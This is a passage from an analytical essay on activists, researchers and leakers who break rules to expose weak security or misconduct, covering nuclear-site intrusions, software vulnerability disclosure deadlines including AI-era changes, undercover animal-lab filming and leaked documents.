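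The break-in also gave little evidence about security at other nuclear sites. A DOE review found that the weaknesses were concentrated at Y-12, and that the other weapons sites holding the most dangerous material would probably have stopped a similar intrusion. This finding deserves some caution because Y-12 itself had good ratings before July 2012, but one break-in at Y-12 can't refute it.

### Sabotage or protest?

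Prosecutors first charged the three with trespassing, a minor offence, and with damaging government property. When they refused to plead guilty, the government replaced the trespassing charge with one under the Sabotage Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A jury convicted them on both counts in May 2013. In February 2014 a judge sentenced Rice to 35 months and the two men to 62 months each, and ordered them to pay $52,953, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee, in *Three Individuals Convicted Of Sabotage At The Y-12 National Security Complex Sentenced* (2014). The appeals court put the damage at about $8,000.

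The appeal court had to decide whether the protesters had intended to interfere with the national defence. The government pointed out that they wanted nuclear disarmament. Two of the three judges said that disarmament was their motive, or ultimate reason for acting, but that their intent, or immediate purpose in cutting the fences and hanging banners, was to protest. To prove sabotage, the government had to show that the protesters meant to weaken the country's ability to wage war or defend itself, or knew that their actions almost certainly would. The judges gave the example of slashing a fighter jet's tyres, which is sabotage at a front-line base in Alaska but not in a museum. The government had not argued that the shutdown affected the nuclear arsenal.

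The third judge, Danny Boggs, thought the jury had been entitled to convict. Walli had testified that he wanted "all the criminal activities to stop", by which he meant work on nuclear weapons. Boggs argued that people who invade a weapons plant to stop its work intend to obstruct that work, even if they have little chance of success, and that the law sets no minimum amount of obstruction.

The court overturned the sabotage convictions in May 2015 but left the property damage convictions in place. The government decided not to challenge the ruling, according to WGBH's *Released From Prison, Nuclear Protest Nun Now Likely to Stay Free* (2015). In September a judge resentenced all three to time already served, plus probation, as The Catholic Sun's *Plowshares activists resentenced to time served for nuclear protest* (2015) reported.

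### Was better security a success?

Rice, Walli and Boertje-Obed went to Y-12 to promote disarmament, not to improve the site's security. Rice said they had been able to "begin the work of disarmament". Ralph Hutchison, who coordinated a local peace group, said in a statement carried by Nukewatch that they had specifically wanted to oppose a new multi-billion-dollar uranium plant at the site. The government went on to build the plant, so they failed by their own standard. Stronger fences may also have helped the weapons programme by making the site easier to justify politically.

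Their defence nevertheless told the jury that the break-in had benefited Y-12 because security improved afterwards. The prosecutor answered that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were still a tragedy, even though air travel became more secure after them. The comparison is harsh on three people who hurt nobody, but the reasoning is sound, because causing an improvement doesn't by itself justify what someone did.

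Someone who mainly fears that terrorists will steal uranium could still be glad of the break-in. To that person, the guards' failure mattered far more than the painted slogans, and the repairs were a gain even though the trespassers had a different aim.

### Greenpeace in French nuclear plants

Unlike the pacifists at Y-12, Greenpeace used break-ins in France partly to draw attention to weak security, though it also wanted to close reactors. On 5 December 2011 it sent several teams to nuclear sites, and activists got into two power stations, Nogent-sur-Seine and Cruas. Philippe Meunier, a conservative member of parliament, called the operation irresponsible but added that the "success" of even one team raised questions about security (Meunier, in *Question écrite n° 127162*).

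In July 2013, 29 activists entered the Tricastin plant in southern France, and a court later gave them suspended prison sentences. Le Monde's *Tricastin trois mois de prison avec sursis pour les militants de Greenpeace* (2014) reports that they wanted to expose the plant's weak security and draw attention to its age. Their entry was good evidence that security was weak, but it didn't show that the plant's age was a problem. A court also convicted twelve activists for a later entry at Gravelines, on the north coast. They were warning about flooding from the sea, according to Ground News' *Greenpeace Sentenced to 30 000 Euros Fine After the Intrusion of Activists*, but their entry didn't show whether the plant could flood.

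About 55 activists entered the Fessenheim nuclear plant, near the German border, in March 2014. The prefect, the government's local representative, admitted that there were lessons to learn but said that officers would have opened fire on terrorists (Le Monde's *Intrusion dans la centrale de Fessenheim* (2014)). This is a serious objection to treating the entry as a test, because if guards recognise protesters and hold their fire, the protesters will get further than armed attackers would.

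The objection is weaker if guards can't reliably tell protesters from attackers, because attackers could then pose as protesters. It also doesn't excuse a fence that fails to delay anybody, and it doesn't apply to Y-12, where the guards didn't notice the intruders in time to decide whether to shoot.

The French courts were fairly lenient. The Fessenheim activists each received a two-month suspended sentence, less than the prosecutor had asked for (Barroux, 2014, *Intrusion à Fessenheim*). Meunier's reaction had hardened, though. In *Question écrite n° 52609*, he asked the interior minister what the operation had cost the state and whether Greenpeace would have to pay, but he didn't ask how the activists had got in.

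### The inquiry of 2018

On 12 October 2017 activists crossed two barriers at the Cattenom plant in north-eastern France and set off fireworks inside the grounds. EDF, which runs France's nuclear power stations, said the plant's security was unaffected, while Greenpeace asked whether EDF was waiting for a malicious attack before it stopped denying the problem (Fortune's *Protesters Broke Into a Nuclear Power Plant to Prove How Badly Defended* (2017)). On 28 November activists got into the Cruas-Meysse plant, which Greenpeace had also entered in 2011. This suggests that EDF had not fixed the weakness in six years, or that the activists had found another.

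A parliamentary committee immediately held hearings with Greenpeace, EDF and the nuclear safety authorities. In December, members of the governing party proposed a full inquiry. Barbara Pompili, a former Green who chaired the committee, gave the reasons in *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution tendant à la création d'une commission* (Pompili, 2018). She cited the repeated intrusions, an explosion at one plant, suspect steel in a new reactor and a dyke near Tricastin that might have failed. The intrusions alone might not have led to an inquiry, but they seem to explain why it covered security as well as accidents.

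The two intrusions were Greenpeace's best evidence and had helped to bring about the inquiry, but the inquiry could not examine them because prosecutions were under way and French rules bar parliament from investigating matters before the courts. The members did hear Greenpeace's nuclear campaigner, Yannick Rousselet, in February 2018 (Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Yannick Rousselet, responsable nucléaire de Greenpeace France* (2018)). This is close to what Gamson meant by acceptance, although parliament might well have invited such a prominent critic even without the intrusions.

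The final report, published that July, found that French plants were "not designed to withstand terrorist-like aggression" and proposed 33 improvements, including more police at nuclear sites (Nuclear Engineering International, *French commission highlights safety concerns*). In *Rapport de la commission de l'Assemblée nationale sur la sûreté* (2018), EDF complained of inaccuracies in the commission's report. Greenpeace had won official support for its claim about security but had not ended nuclear power. Meanwhile, a court convicted the Cattenom activists and imposed a €20,000 fine in the case against Greenpeace France (Delano, *Cattenom activists appeal sentence*).

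### Tests with official backing

Government investigators have also lied to expose weak safeguards. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), as the auditing office is now called, reported that its investigators had taken 28 days to get a licence for radioactive materials from the NRC for a company that did not exist. The investigators found willing suppliers but did not take delivery of any radioactive material. Within weeks the NRC issued stricter guidance on checking new applicants.

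The deception resembled an activist's false job application, and the NRC had not agreed to it. The permission came from Congress, which has authority over the NRC and had asked for the investigation. This arrangement allows a realistic test because the people being tested don't know about it, but somebody else does and can vouch for the testers if the police turn up. At Y-12, nobody could have vouched for an 82-year-old woman walking through an area where guards were allowed to kill intruders.

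The investigators could also decide in advance to stop once they had the licence and the sellers' offers, which were enough to prove their point. Kuykendall and Merrill could have shown that they had access to the fuel without pouring anything on it, perhaps with a dated photograph, though that would have drawn less press coverage.

An officially backed test doesn't guarantee a lasting repair. GAO tried again with three new applications and reported in 2016 that one had succeeded. But auditors can keep returning to the same weakness without going to prison, and they can do so without deception. GAO's 1977 review of nuclear plants found guards with as little as four hours' training, and by 1983 the NRC had carried out GAO's recommendations. NRC and industry officials told GAO that the review had prompted the improvements. GAO was reporting on its own success, but none of the nuclear plant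 break-ins described here has such a clear record of repairs.

Researchers including Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested companies that make DNA to order. With the FBI's approval, they ordered genetic fragments of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Good screening should have stopped the orders, but 36 of 38 suppliers filled them, according to results made public in 2024. The test showed that the researchers could buy the fragments, but it didn't show that a terrorist could have turned them into a working virus. A supplier might also fairly say that the sale was legal and the buyers were harmless.

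The DNA researchers had official approval and had limited the possible harm, but they had no equivalent of the NRC to report to. At the time, no US law required all suppliers to screen their orders. The NRC could tighten its own licensing within weeks, and a software flaw also usually has one party able to repair it, the program's maker. Each of the 36 DNA suppliers, however, had to decide whether to pay for better screening that its competitors might do without.

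## Publishing flaws and disabling devices to force repairs

The maker of a faulty program can usually repair it, but in the early 1990s many makers had little reason to. Repairs take programmers away from work that earns money, and when criminals use a flaw, most of the loss falls on customers. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2007) recalls that companies used to ignore flaws that researchers reported privately. Some threatened to sue if the researchers went public. If researchers announced a flaw without details, companies called it theoretical.

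Publishing the details of a flaw made it harder for the maker to delay a repair. Customers learned that they were at risk and could complain, stop using the product or buy another. Attackers learned about the flaw too, so every week without a repair could bring more break-ins and bad press. Someone who publishes an unrepaired flaw therefore endangers the maker's customers to get the maker to act. That is coercion in the sense used here, although the threat is to publish true information, which is usually legal.

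### From Bugtraq to 90 days

In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post security flaws. CERT, a coordinating centre at Carnegie Mellon University, already sent advisories, but they were often vague. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, report that critics thought the pressure that publishing flaws put on makers amounted to extortion. Supporters answered that attackers already knew many of the flaws, and that people running computer systems needed the details to defend themselves.

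Microsoft became the main target. In 1997 a programmer released a tool that exposed a weakness in how Windows NT protected passwords, and Microsoft denied that the weakness was a security flaw. Hackers kept embarrassing the company at conferences, and one group released a program that let its users take control of other people's Windows computers. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company began hiring its former critics.

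Goerzen and Coleman give the hackers much of the credit. But in 2001, worms (malicious programs that spread by themselves) infected hundreds of thousands of computers running Microsoft software. The worms probably worried Microsoft's customers more than conference talks did.

Microsoft also used the worms to argue against publishing flaws. Scott Culp, who managed its security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and accused researchers of arming attackers, as Schneier (2001) recounts in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*. The security researcher Marcus Ranum had already told a conference that full disclosure encouraged "armies of script kiddies", unskilled attackers who use other people's tools. He also said that many people published flaws for money or attention, according to Computerworld's *Debate erupts over disclosure of software security holes*.

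Coordinated disclosure was a compromise that gave makers time to work on a repair before a flaw was published. CERT limited that time to 45 days in 2000, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set a 90-day limit when it started in 2014. Schneier thinks the threat of publication works almost as well as publication itself, but only while researchers are willing to carry it out.

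Google's researchers had previously let makers decide when to release details of a flaw. According to Project Zero (2019), after more than a decade of this, many repairs still took over six months and some never came. Soon one of the new deadlines expired two days before Microsoft was due to release its monthly repairs, and Project Zero published the details anyway. Microsoft complained that its customers might suffer. The team then introduced a 14-day grace period for makers that had a repair on the way.

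By July 2025, makers had repaired 95.5 per cent of the flaws in time, and Project Zero had published 95 flaws that had no repair available.

### How much does publication speed up repairs?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tried to measure the effect of publication. They combined CERT's records with those of SecurityFocus, the company that by then ran Bugtraq, to compare how makers handled secret and public flaws, including flaws that became public before the maker had repaired them. They adjusted for differences such as the flaw's severity. At any given moment, a maker that had not yet released a repair was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public.

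The number of days this saves depends on how long the repair would have taken anyway. If a maker had a 1 per cent chance of releasing a repair each day, customers would wait 100 days on average. Raising the chance to 2.5 per cent would cut the wait to 40 days. But if the maker was already going to finish within a week, the wait could shrink by only a few days.

It is difficult to compare how quickly makers repair public and private flaws because researchers choose which flaws to publish. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reanalysed data that researchers had shared, covering 2001 to 2003. Before any adjustment, public flaws went unrepaired for longer than private ones. The blogger suggests that people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that makers repaired those first.

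After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger estimated that repairs took 35 per cent longer for privately reported flaws. This estimate is unreliable. The blogger calls the model's quality very poor, and appears to have read a positive coefficient as a slower repair, when in this type of model it normally means a faster one. Still, the unadjusted data suggest that Arora and colleagues' result depends heavily on how well they allowed for severity.

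Later figures from Project Zero are encouraging but have no comparison group. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, reports that makers took an average of 52 days to fix flaws the team had found in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. The samples were small, and the team may have picked software that was easier to repair. Makers may also have put Project Zero's reports ahead of others because those reports came with a deadline. If so, the deadline sped up some repairs by delaying others, and customers gained less than the drop in the average suggests.

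Faster repairs also may not have made customers safer overall, since some may have been attacked while they waited. Arora and colleagues' estimate leaves out this harm. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws that researchers disclosed in full with others they disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the potential targets.

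Project Zero answers that its publications hardly help attackers, because each typically describes only one of the several flaws an attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to find the rest could usually have managed without its help. This is plausible for a technical report but not for a ready-made tool like the one for taking over Windows computers. Project Zero also has an interest in defending its own policy.

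### The Jeep recall

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, was driving it on a highway in St. Louis. Greenberg had agreed to take part. The researchers cut power to the wheels, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic, among drivers who had not agreed to the demonstration.

Miller and Valasek had been sharing their findings with the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, for about nine months. The company had released a repair a few days before Wired published the story, but owners had to install it themselves from a USB stick or take the car to a dealer. Many owners would probably never have heard of it. Three days after the story appeared, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The cars' mobile network also blocked the route the researchers had taken.

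So private reporting was enough to get a repair written, but publicity seems to have got the repair to far more owners. The company said it did not condone publishing instructions for hacking cars. The researchers left out part of their method when they presented the work that August.

Nobody was hurt, but the risk on the highway was unnecessary. A test on a closed track would have shown the same flaw in the Jeep, though it would have made a less frightening article. Miller and Valasek may have thought they needed a frightening one. Carmakers had played down their earlier demonstrations because the two researchers had been sitting inside the car with a laptop plugged in.

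The following year Fiat Chrysler began paying outsiders who reported flaws. Since 2022, carmakers seeking approval for new models in the European Union have had to show how they manage cyber security. The Jeep hack probably strengthened the case for such rules, but regulators would have had reason to act anyway as more cars went online.

### Betting against St. Jude

MedSec, a small security company, found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and took them to an investment firm, Muddy Waters, instead of the manufacturer. Muddy Waters sold St. Jude's shares short, which is a bet that the price will fall, and agreed to give MedSec part of the profit. In August 2016 Muddy Waters published a report alleging that attackers could interfere with St. Jude's pacemakers and defibrillators. The shares closed about 5 per cent lower the day the report came out.

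MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, said they had feared that St. Jude would hide the problem if warned privately. St. Jude denied the allegations and sued for defamation. Researchers at the University of Michigan also questioned some of the evidence, because a device that the report said had crashed could have been working normally. Patients had no good way to judge the claims, because the report withheld technical details, which protected patients but made the claims harder to check, and its authors stood to gain from the alarm.

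In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that attackers could exploit flaws in St. Jude's home transmitters to reach the implants. Abbott, which had just bought St. Jude, released an automatic update for the transmitters. In April the FDA sent Abbott a warning letter criticizing St. Jude's handling of risks identified in a 2014 outside assessment. The FDA's findings support Bone's suspicion, though MedSec never gave St. Jude a chance to disprove it.

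The devices did become more secure. In August 2017 the FDA approved an update for about 465,000 pacemakers in use in the United States. Patients, who had already spent months worrying about their implants, had to visit a clinic to get the update and accept a very small risk that it would make the pacemaker malfunction. Shareholders who sold in the panic lost money. The FDA knew of no attack that had harmed a patient.

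Muddy Waters' bet against the shares is harder to defend than the publication. A researcher who sets the maker a deadline gets what they asked for when the maker repairs the flaw. Muddy Waters made money if the shares fell, whether or not anyone repaired anything, and a quick, convincing repair could have reduced its profit.

### BrickerBot

In 2016 criminals used a program called Mirai to take over hundreds of thousands of poorly protected cameras, routers and other devices, then used them to knock major websites offline. BrickerBot, a program that security researchers noticed in early 2017, attacked similar devices and left them unusable. Somebody calling himself the Janit0r claimed to have written it so that criminals couldn't use the devices. That December he announced his retirement and claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices, a number that nobody has confirmed.

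The owners bore most of the harm, although few of them could have known that their devices were insecure. In April 2017, customers of Sierra Tel, a small telephone company in California, lost their internet connections when their modems stopped working, and the company had to repair or replace the modems. The Janit0r claimed responsibility. He could not have known what people were using each connection for, so he could not rule out cutting somebody off in an emergency.

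A disabled camera can't attack a website, so BrickerBot may have given criminals fewer devices to use for a while. But they went on building new versions of Mirai. BrickerBot also put little pressure on manufacturers, who lost money only if customers demanded refunds or recognised the cause and bought a different brand. An owner who thought the camera had just broken might buy the same model again.

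There is little sign that BrickerBot contributed to the stricter rules that makers of connected devices now face in some countries. Since April 2024, for example, Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on many consumer devices and required manufacturers to say how people can report flaws. Legislators already had ample reason to act because of Mirai, which came before BrickerBot.

### Why disclosure deadlines became accepted

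Makers that once accused researchers of extortion now run programmes that pay them for finding flaws. One reason is that other people could check the researchers' claims. If Microsoft denied a flaw, any competent programmer with a copy of Windows could test for it without having to trust the hacker's character or politics. A researcher who published false alarms would soon lose credibility.

The demand was also narrow. A maker could meet it by repairing one flaw and stay in business, perhaps with a better product, whereas Huntingdon Life Sciences could satisfy its opponents only by closing. The Janit0r's victims could not meet any demand, because their devices stopped working before they knew anyone objected to them.

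Rules then made the pressure predictable. Project Zero announces its deadline in advance and applies it to Google's products as well as its competitors'. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows exceptions if delay would prevent very widespread harm, and the team has granted five in 12 years. In 2025 it also began naming the maker and product within about a week of each report (Willis, 2025). Governments have adopted parts of the system. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), US civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must have policies for handling disclosures. Since 2023, companies seeking US approval for new connected medical devices have had to include a plan for coordinated disclosure.

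Because publication was mostly legal, researchers could use their own names and build careers on their findings, which arsonists and people who send threats cannot do. They were also lucky in their timing. Goerzen and Coleman describe how demand for security experts grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when hackers had already started to present themselves as professionals. But acceptance was never complete, and *Recent Developments in Full Disclosure* (Schneier, 2011) described an "uneasy truce" between researchers and makers that seemed to be breaking down.

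### AI and shorter deadlines

A 90-day deadline is reasonably safe if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. According to an older estimate cited in *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), other people rediscovered only about 5.7 per cent of privately held flaws each year. AI models have made it much less safe to assume that nobody else will find a flaw, because a flaw that one model finds may be easy for another to find. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, within six weeks. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date.

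The following month, two organisations that report many flaws announced shorter deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

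Project Zero also ended its grace period and stopped waiting an extra 30 days after a repair before publishing details of the flaw. That wait was meant to give customers time to install the repair. Silvanovich argues that it no longer protects them, because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the repair almost immediately.

Makers told Project Zero that shortening its deadline abruptly could expose customers while companies were still speeding up their work. They also warned that staff might put Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe flaws, and that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. The last warning is especially awkward because disclosure deadlines gained acceptance by being achievable. Partly because of these warnings, the team is shortening the deadline in stages.

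It is doubtful that makers can repair flaws within 30 days. Lbath and colleagues found that publicly recorded flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Repair times hardly changed. At the Zero Day Initiative, which gives makers 120 days, the median repair has taken between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Makers may have been working to that deadline, so a shorter one could speed them up, but they would have to become more than three times as fast.

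Small open-source projects face a harder problem, because many are run by volunteers and a threat to publish doesn't give them more time to make repairs. By November 2026, maintainers had repaired only 165 of 3,216 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them directly, though some reports were probably too recent for a repair. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) points out that maintainers still have to work out whether a reported flaw is exploitable. Anthropic promises to send proposed repairs where possible and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before reporting large numbers of flaws to it.

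The case for hurrying rests more on demonstrations of what AI can do, and on incidents like the one in PHP, than on a general rise in the speed of attacks. Lbath and colleagues found that, among flaws attackers exploited soon after publication, the median time before the US government listed them as exploited had stayed between two and five days since 2022. But such lists miss undetected attacks, and more customers would be harmed by the time a rise became clear.

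Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw found with AI as already public, which is close to the full disclosure of the 1990s. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed a five-stage process in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

Makers can also use AI to find their own flaws before outsiders do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding them. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that these firms more than doubled their disclosures compared with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access, and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the firms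 and Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules. The results also may not apply to volunteer projects, since these firms could afford to pay people to make repairs.

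## Undercover filming, stolen records and leaked documents

Outsiders can't check claims about an animal laboratory, a plutonium plant or an AI company the way a programmer can test for a reported software flaw, because the evidence is behind a locked door or on a private network. People who believed something was wrong in such places have taken jobs under false pretences, stolen tapes and copied documents they had promised to keep secret.

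Breaking the rules only gets the information out, and whether it then persuades people depends on its merits. Suppliers who dropped Huntingdon out of fear could return once the fear had passed, but a viewer who has watched a technician punch a beagle won't find the punch more acceptable because the person filming lied to get the job.

A leak can still fail for several reasons. The target may call the material fake or staged, though this is harder if the target produced it. Whoever releases the material may leave out anything that makes the target look better. Some secrets are of no legitimate concern to the public, and courts weigh the public interest in a document against the owner's right to keep it confidential. Even a leak that convinces nearly everyone may change very little unless somebody can act on it, such as an agency that can withdraw a grant or a licence.

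### Silver Spring and the Pennsylvania tapes

Alex Pacheco, the volunteer at the Silver Spring laboratory in 1981, had recently co-founded People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA). Edward Taub, the psychologist who ran the laboratory, had cut sensory nerves in monkeys' arms to find out whether they could learn to use limbs they couldn't feel. Pacheco photographed filthy cages and untreated wounds and, while Taub was on holiday, brought in vets and scientists, who signed statements about what they saw. Police raided the laboratory that September and took away 17 monkeys.

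Taub said that Pacheco had staged photographs and that the cleaners had not come during the holiday. The outside witnesses made staging harder to believe, but they couldn't say how clean the lab had been a month earlier. A judge convicted Taub on six counts of failing to provide adequate veterinary care. At a second trial, a jury convicted him on only one count. Maryland's highest court overturned that conviction in 1983, holding that the state's cruelty law did not cover federally funded research. Taub later drew on the monkey experiments to develop a therapy that helps stroke patients regain the use of an arm.

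In May 1984, members of the Animal Liberation Front broke into a head-injury laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, damaged equipment and took about 60 hours of videotape. The researchers had filmed their own experiments, in which a machine jerked baboons' heads to cause the kind of brain damage people suffer in car crashes. PETA edited the tapes into a 26-minute film that showed researchers joking about injured animals.

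The researchers had made the tapes themselves, so they could hardly say that an activist had staged the scenes, but they could object to the editing. PETA's film showed that the bad moments had happened, but viewers could not tell from it how common they were, because it was less than 1 per cent as long as the tapes. A laboratory that behaved properly 99 per cent of the time would still have produced 36 minutes of bad footage, ten minutes more than the length of the film.

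Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the work, obtained the full tapes and had vets watch them. They concluded that PETA had greatly exaggerated the laboratory's faults, but that it had seriously violated the rules on animal care. In July 1985 about a hundred protesters occupied NIH offices, and on the fourth day the health secretary, Margaret Heckler, suspended the funding. The sit-in probably explains the timing, while the tapes and the NIH's findings gave Heckler a reason she could defend to scientists. The baboon experiments ended, but by the 1990s researchers at the university were publishing work on similar injuries in pigs.

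That December Congress passed its new rules on laboratory animals as part of a farm bill. Each laboratory had to set up a committee with at least one outside member to review its treatment of animals, and researchers had to consider ways to reduce pain. The exposures certainly contributed, since Pacheco had testified at a congressional hearing within weeks of the Silver Spring raid. The Maryland ruling probably also helped, by showing that state cruelty laws might not protect these animals. But welfare societies had been lobbying for better rules for years, and the law suited them better than it suited PETA. It didn't ban any experiments, and the regulations left out rats and mice, the animals laboratories used most.

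### The film inside Huntingdon

Zoe Broughton, an undercover journalist, worked as a technician at Huntingdon for about ten weeks before Channel 4 broadcast her film in March 1997. Two technicians admitted cruelty offences in court. The government threatened to withdraw the company's licence unless it improved, and Huntingdon made enough changes to keep it.

This was a fairly clear success for undercover filming. The company couldn't defend what viewers had seen, the guilty pleas confirmed it, and the government had the power to close the laboratory. But the government only corrected the abuse. Punching a beagle was illegal, while giving it a drug to find out what dose made it ill was legal and often compulsory. Someone appalled by the punching could still accept the drug tests, so the film did much less for people who wanted the laboratory closed. Two years later, some of them founded SHAC.

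Huntingdon fought back harder in the United States, where a PETA infiltrator had filmed at the company's New Jersey laboratory. Huntingdon sued, and PETA gave up its material to settle the case.

### Tübingen

Nikos Logothetis, a neuroscientist at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany, studied perception in macaques using electrodes in their brains. An infiltrator from the animal rights group Soko Tierschutz got a job there as an animal keeper and filmed secretly for several months. In September 2014 German television broadcast the footage, which showed monkeys with bleeding head wounds and one that seemed partly paralysed.

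Martinez-Sanchez and Leech (2015), in *The Challenging Road towards a Unified Animal Research Network in Europe*, call the seven-minute film from the investigation "misleading" but don't say which images were misleading. They worked for an association that promotes animal research. The institute's defenders argued that the film presented rare complications after surgery as routine. That may be true, and as in the Pennsylvania case, months of filming would probably catch some complications even in a well-run laboratory. But it doesn't settle whether staff treated those particular animals properly, which prosecutors went on to investigate.

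Logothetis announced in 2015 that he would stop working with primates and switch to rodents. He cited threats and insults against himself and his family, and too little support from colleagues and scientific organisations. So the film worked through the intimidation it attracted as well as by persuading people, and without that intimidation he might well have carried on. Other evidence suggests that such pictures persuade less than campaigners might hope. *Public controversy and citizens' attitude formation about animal research* (Link, Emde-Lachmund and colleagues, 2024) found that images of suffering animals in balanced news articles did little to change readers' opinions.

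Prosecutors dropped most of the allegations but accused Logothetis and two colleagues of waiting too long to put down three sick monkeys. The Max Planck Society then took away his responsibility for animal experiments, which angered many neuroscientists. In December 2018, weeks before the trial was due to start, the court dropped the case after a new expert report weakened it. The accused paid a sum of money, which under German law is not a finding of guilt.

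Primate research at the institute had already ended in 2017. Soko Tierschutz could call this a bigger victory than any it had won in court. But in 2020 it emerged that Logothetis was moving to a new primate research centre in Shanghai. German scientists also became more willing to defend their work. Martinez-Sanchez and Leech report that Germany's main research bodies had shelved plans for an organisation to speak up for animal research, but promptly revived them after the film.

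### The Imutran papers

In 2000 someone sent a large set of confidential papers to Uncaged Campaigns, a small British animal rights group. The papers came from Imutran, a Cambridge company owned by Novartis that was transplanting organs from genetically modified pigs into monkeys and baboons. Imutran hoped pig organs would one day save patients waiting for a human donor. Critics objected to the animals' suffering, and some scientists feared that pig viruses could spread to people.

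Uncaged published its findings in September 2000, and the Daily Express reported them. Within days Imutran obtained an injunction against further publication, which the High Court extended in January 2001. The judge thought Imutran would probably win its claims of breach of confidence and copyright infringement. Uncaged could still show the papers to regulators, and the judge considered specialists better able than the public to assess such technical documents.

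Sending the papers to the regulator is reasonable if the regulator is independent of the problem. But Uncaged's complaint was partly about the Home Office, which had licensed the experiments and classified their severity, so sending it the papers meant asking officials to judge their own decisions. The case ended in a 2003 settlement that let Uncaged publish more than a thousand pages.

By then there was little left in Cambridge to campaign against, because Novartis had announced in the same month as the leak that it would close Imutran there and move the work into a joint venture in the United States. The leak is unlikely to have caused the closure, since companies rarely arrange a joint venture in a few days. Uncaged won the right to publish, but research continued elsewhere, and in 2022 surgeons in Maryland put a genetically modified pig's heart into a living patient.

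### Karen Silkwood

In 1974 Karen Silkwood, a technician and union activist at Kerr-McGee's plutonium plant in Oklahoma, gave a detailed list of violations to the Atomic Energy Commission, then the nuclear regulator. Three months later, on 13 November, she died in a car crash on her way to meet a New York Times reporter. Colleagues said she had been carrying a folder of plant records, but it was never found. Some people suspected murder, but nobody has proved it.

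Without the folder, other people had to support Silkwood's claims. Evans's *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* describes the 1979 trial of her family's lawsuit against the company over the plutonium found in her body. James Smith, a former supervisor, testified that 40 pounds of plutonium were unaccounted for and supported her findings about safety violations. His testimony is more convincing because he admitted he hadn't much liked her. Another former employee said that a supervisor had told him to ship fuel rods known to be defective.

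Silkwood's opponents had suggested that she contaminated herself to embarrass Kerr-McGee, which she denied. The jury found the company negligent and awarded $505,000 in damages plus $10 million as punishment. The Three Mile Island accident had happened three weeks into the trial and may have influenced the jurors. After years of appeals, Kerr-McGee settled for $1.38 million in 1986.

The appeals led to a 1984 Supreme Court ruling that juries could award punitive damages against nuclear companies under state law, even though the federal government regulates nuclear safety. Congress had also acted in 1978, after Silkwood's death, to protect nuclear workers who report violations, and her fame may have helped. The plant had closed in 1975.

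### Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, secretly took about 60 photographs inside it before he left in 1985. He had come to oppose nuclear weapons. The Sunday Times had nuclear experts question him and study the pictures, then published the story in October 1986. The newspaper estimated that Israel had made enough material for 100 to 200 bombs, far more than most outsiders had assumed.

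The photographs were convincing evidence that Israel was making parts for nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence of how many weapons it had, which depended on how much plutonium the plant had produced. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has more recently estimated the arsenal at about 90 warheads, so the newspaper's estimate may have been too high.

Before Vanunu's disclosure appeared in print, an Israeli agent persuaded him to fly from London to Rome, where other agents drugged him and shipped him to Israel. A closed court convicted him of treason and espionage and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, more than 11 of which he spent in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel continued to restrict his travel and his contact with foreigners.

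Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. It has not signed the treaty that would oblige it to admit international inspectors to Dimona, and its main ally, the United States, did not force it to disarm. Vanunu's evidence was authentic and of obvious public importance, but nobody with the power to act on it wanted to.

### Snowden and Haugen

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a huge collection of secret files about electronic surveillance. They showed that one programme collected records of most Americans' phone calls. A few months earlier, the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to a different surveillance law because the people suing couldn't show that the government was monitoring them. Snowden's documents gave opponents of the phone programme the proof they needed to sue. An appeals court ruled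 the programme unlawful in May 2015, and the following month Congress passed a law to end the bulk collection.

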